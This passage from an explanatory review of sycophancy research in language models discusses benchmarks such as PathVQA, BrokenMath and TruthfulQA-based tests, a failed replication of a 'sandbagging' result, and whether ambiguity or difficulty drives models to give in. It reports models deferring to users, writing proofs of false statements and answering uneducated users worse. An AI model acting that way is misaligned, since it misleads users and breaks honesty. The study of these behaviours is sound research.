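The PathVQA rate is hard to interpret because guessing alone would give 50 percent accuracy. A model that knows 20 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will score 60 percent, and two-thirds of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. The models may therefore have guessed the answers to most of the questions that passed the filter. The ClockQA rate is hard to interpret because it is based on so few correct answers. The five models read only 57 clocks correctly between them, and Mistral Small 4 read just one,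 which determines a fifth of the average.

A later experiment fits the suspicion about PathVQA. For some of the questions where all five kinds of pressure had changed a model's answer, the researchers restored the model's original reasoning and had it answer again. This corrected 79.2 percent of the sycophantic answers on MathVision but only 31.4 percent on PathVQA. If the original answer was a lucky guess, restoring the reasoning behind it would do little to bring it back. Islam and colleagues suggest instead that PathVQA answers depend less on a long derivation.

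Rates also fell when the researchers used only 126 questions that all five models had answered correctly. Gemini 3 Flash's rate dropped from 17.9 to 6.0 percent and Mistral's from 61.4 to 54.6 percent. These questions were probably easier, but part of the fall could come from the different mix of questions, since half came from SB-Bench, compared with 31 percent in the main analysis.

### BrokenMath and problems the model can't solve

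Mathematics can still produce plenty of sycophancy if it is hard enough. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had GPT-5 mini turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements, which an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined. They asked eleven models to prove the 501 false statements and counted a response as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and presented a proof. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of sycophancy, 28.5 percent.

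Petrov and colleagues also tested each model on the original versions of the benchmark's problems, then compared its sycophancy rates on those it had solved and those it hadn't. On the 318 problems that require a proof, GPT-5 was sycophantic on 20.8 percent of those it had solved and 47.2 percent of those it hadn't. All eleven models had higher rates on unsolved problems, although the gap was less than four percentage points for Grok 4 and GPT-OSS-120B. A small AI model graded the proofs for the original versions, and its mistakes may have obscured the difference.

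GPT-5's figures imply that it had solved about a third of the 318 problems, and that about 100 of its 122 false proofs were for problems it couldn't solve. There it may have failed to see that the statement was false, which is a mathematical error and not necessarily deference to the user, so the 20.8 percent rate on problems it had solved is the better measure of sycophancy.

Petrov and colleagues argue that the models are truly deferring, because Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker ones, tried to disprove the false statements 97.7 percent of the time when told to. This shows that the instruction determines which side the model argues, but not that the model knew which side was right. A similar later benchmark, BrokenArXiv, uses research claims that newer papers have refuted. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), BrokenArXiv's judge has a separate category for responses that acknowledge a limitation,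 so it need not count a model as claiming a proof if the model says it couldn't settle the claim.

### A failed replication from 2024

The choice of questions may also explain why an early result failed to replicate. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that models gave worse answers to users who seemed very uneducated, a form of sycophancy they called sandbagging. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

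In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested whether a user's education level affects the accuracy of six newer models. They hand-picked 150 faultless questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy differed by only 0.1 points between users with very high and very low education. With about 4,500 answers per condition, an average difference of more than about two points would probably have been detectable.

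Questions about common falsehoods offer a plausible wrong answer to give an uneducated user, which reasoning problems with one clear answer usually don't. Picking only faultless questions would also have removed many doubtful cases. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend harder benchmarks for newer models. But the models had changed along with the questions, so either change could explain the result. Running TruthfulQA on the newer models would have helped separate the two explanations. The study's other failed replications concerned ways of improving accuracy, such as telling a model to think step by step, and have little bearing on sycophancy.

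### Ambiguity or difficulty

A difficult question has one right answer that the model often misses, while an ambiguous question has more than one defensible answer. Either can make a model waver, but changing an answer to an ambiguous question after hearing the user's view may be reasonable.

The memory experiments seem to support ambiguity as the cause. GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the moral questions than on the science questions, yet with Mem0 it gave in about 12 times as often on the moral ones. The moral dilemmas were meant to exclude controversial norms, but some answers still look debatable. In one dilemma, a bully demands everyone's lunch money, and the keyed answer is that Sam should stand up to him instead of running away. The question also asks what "the user" should do, so a model has some reason to consider a stored note that the user prefers to avoid confrontation.

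BrokenMath is evidence that difficulty alone can make a model sycophantic. Its statements are objectively false, and models accepted them more often when they couldn't solve the original problem. The memory experiments suggest the same. When the user in the stored conversation was right, GPT-5.2 switched to the correct answer on about 40 percent of the science questions it had missed, but when the user was wrong, it switched on only 3 to 4 percent of those it had got right. Some of that difference must come from lucky second attempts and from true claims being easier to support.

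Huang and Zhang come closest to separating the two causes. Besides the moral stories, they used arithmetic questions that have a definite answer and require tracking two counters through many rounds. Among questions on which a model's own answers were split, an opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini 61 points more on the moral stories than on the arithmetic, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 65 points more. Uncertainty alone therefore can't explain how far these two models moved. But Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 68 to 75 points on the arithmetic, so a model can give in even when a question isn't ambiguous.

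The two sets also differ in that a model can recalculate an arithmetic answer but not a moral judgement. Under four of the six polite forms of pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 visibly reworked the arithmetic in 70 to 91 percent of its replies, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. A good way to isolate the effect of checking is to vary how hard the user's claim is to check within one kind of task, as *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) does.

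A cleaner comparison would cross ambiguity with the model's own uncertainty:

| | The model nearly always gives the same answer | The model's answers are split |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on one answer | A short sum | A long calculation |
| Experts accept more than one answer | A dilemma on which the model always takes the same side | A dilemma on which it wavers |

To measure the model's uncertainty, researchers would ask each question about 20 times without pressure. Experts would rate each question's ambiguity, much as QuALITY's careful readers did. All four groups of questions would need the same number of options, the same wording of the pressure, a control without pressure, and answers that are about equally easy to check. Suppose the model gives its usual answer 16 times out of 20 on both the long calculations and the dilemmas on which it wavers. If pressure then changes 30 percent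 of its answers in both groups, uncertainty probably explains the changes. If pressure changes 10 percent of its answers to the calculations and 50 percent of its answers to the dilemmas, ambiguity has a separate effect.
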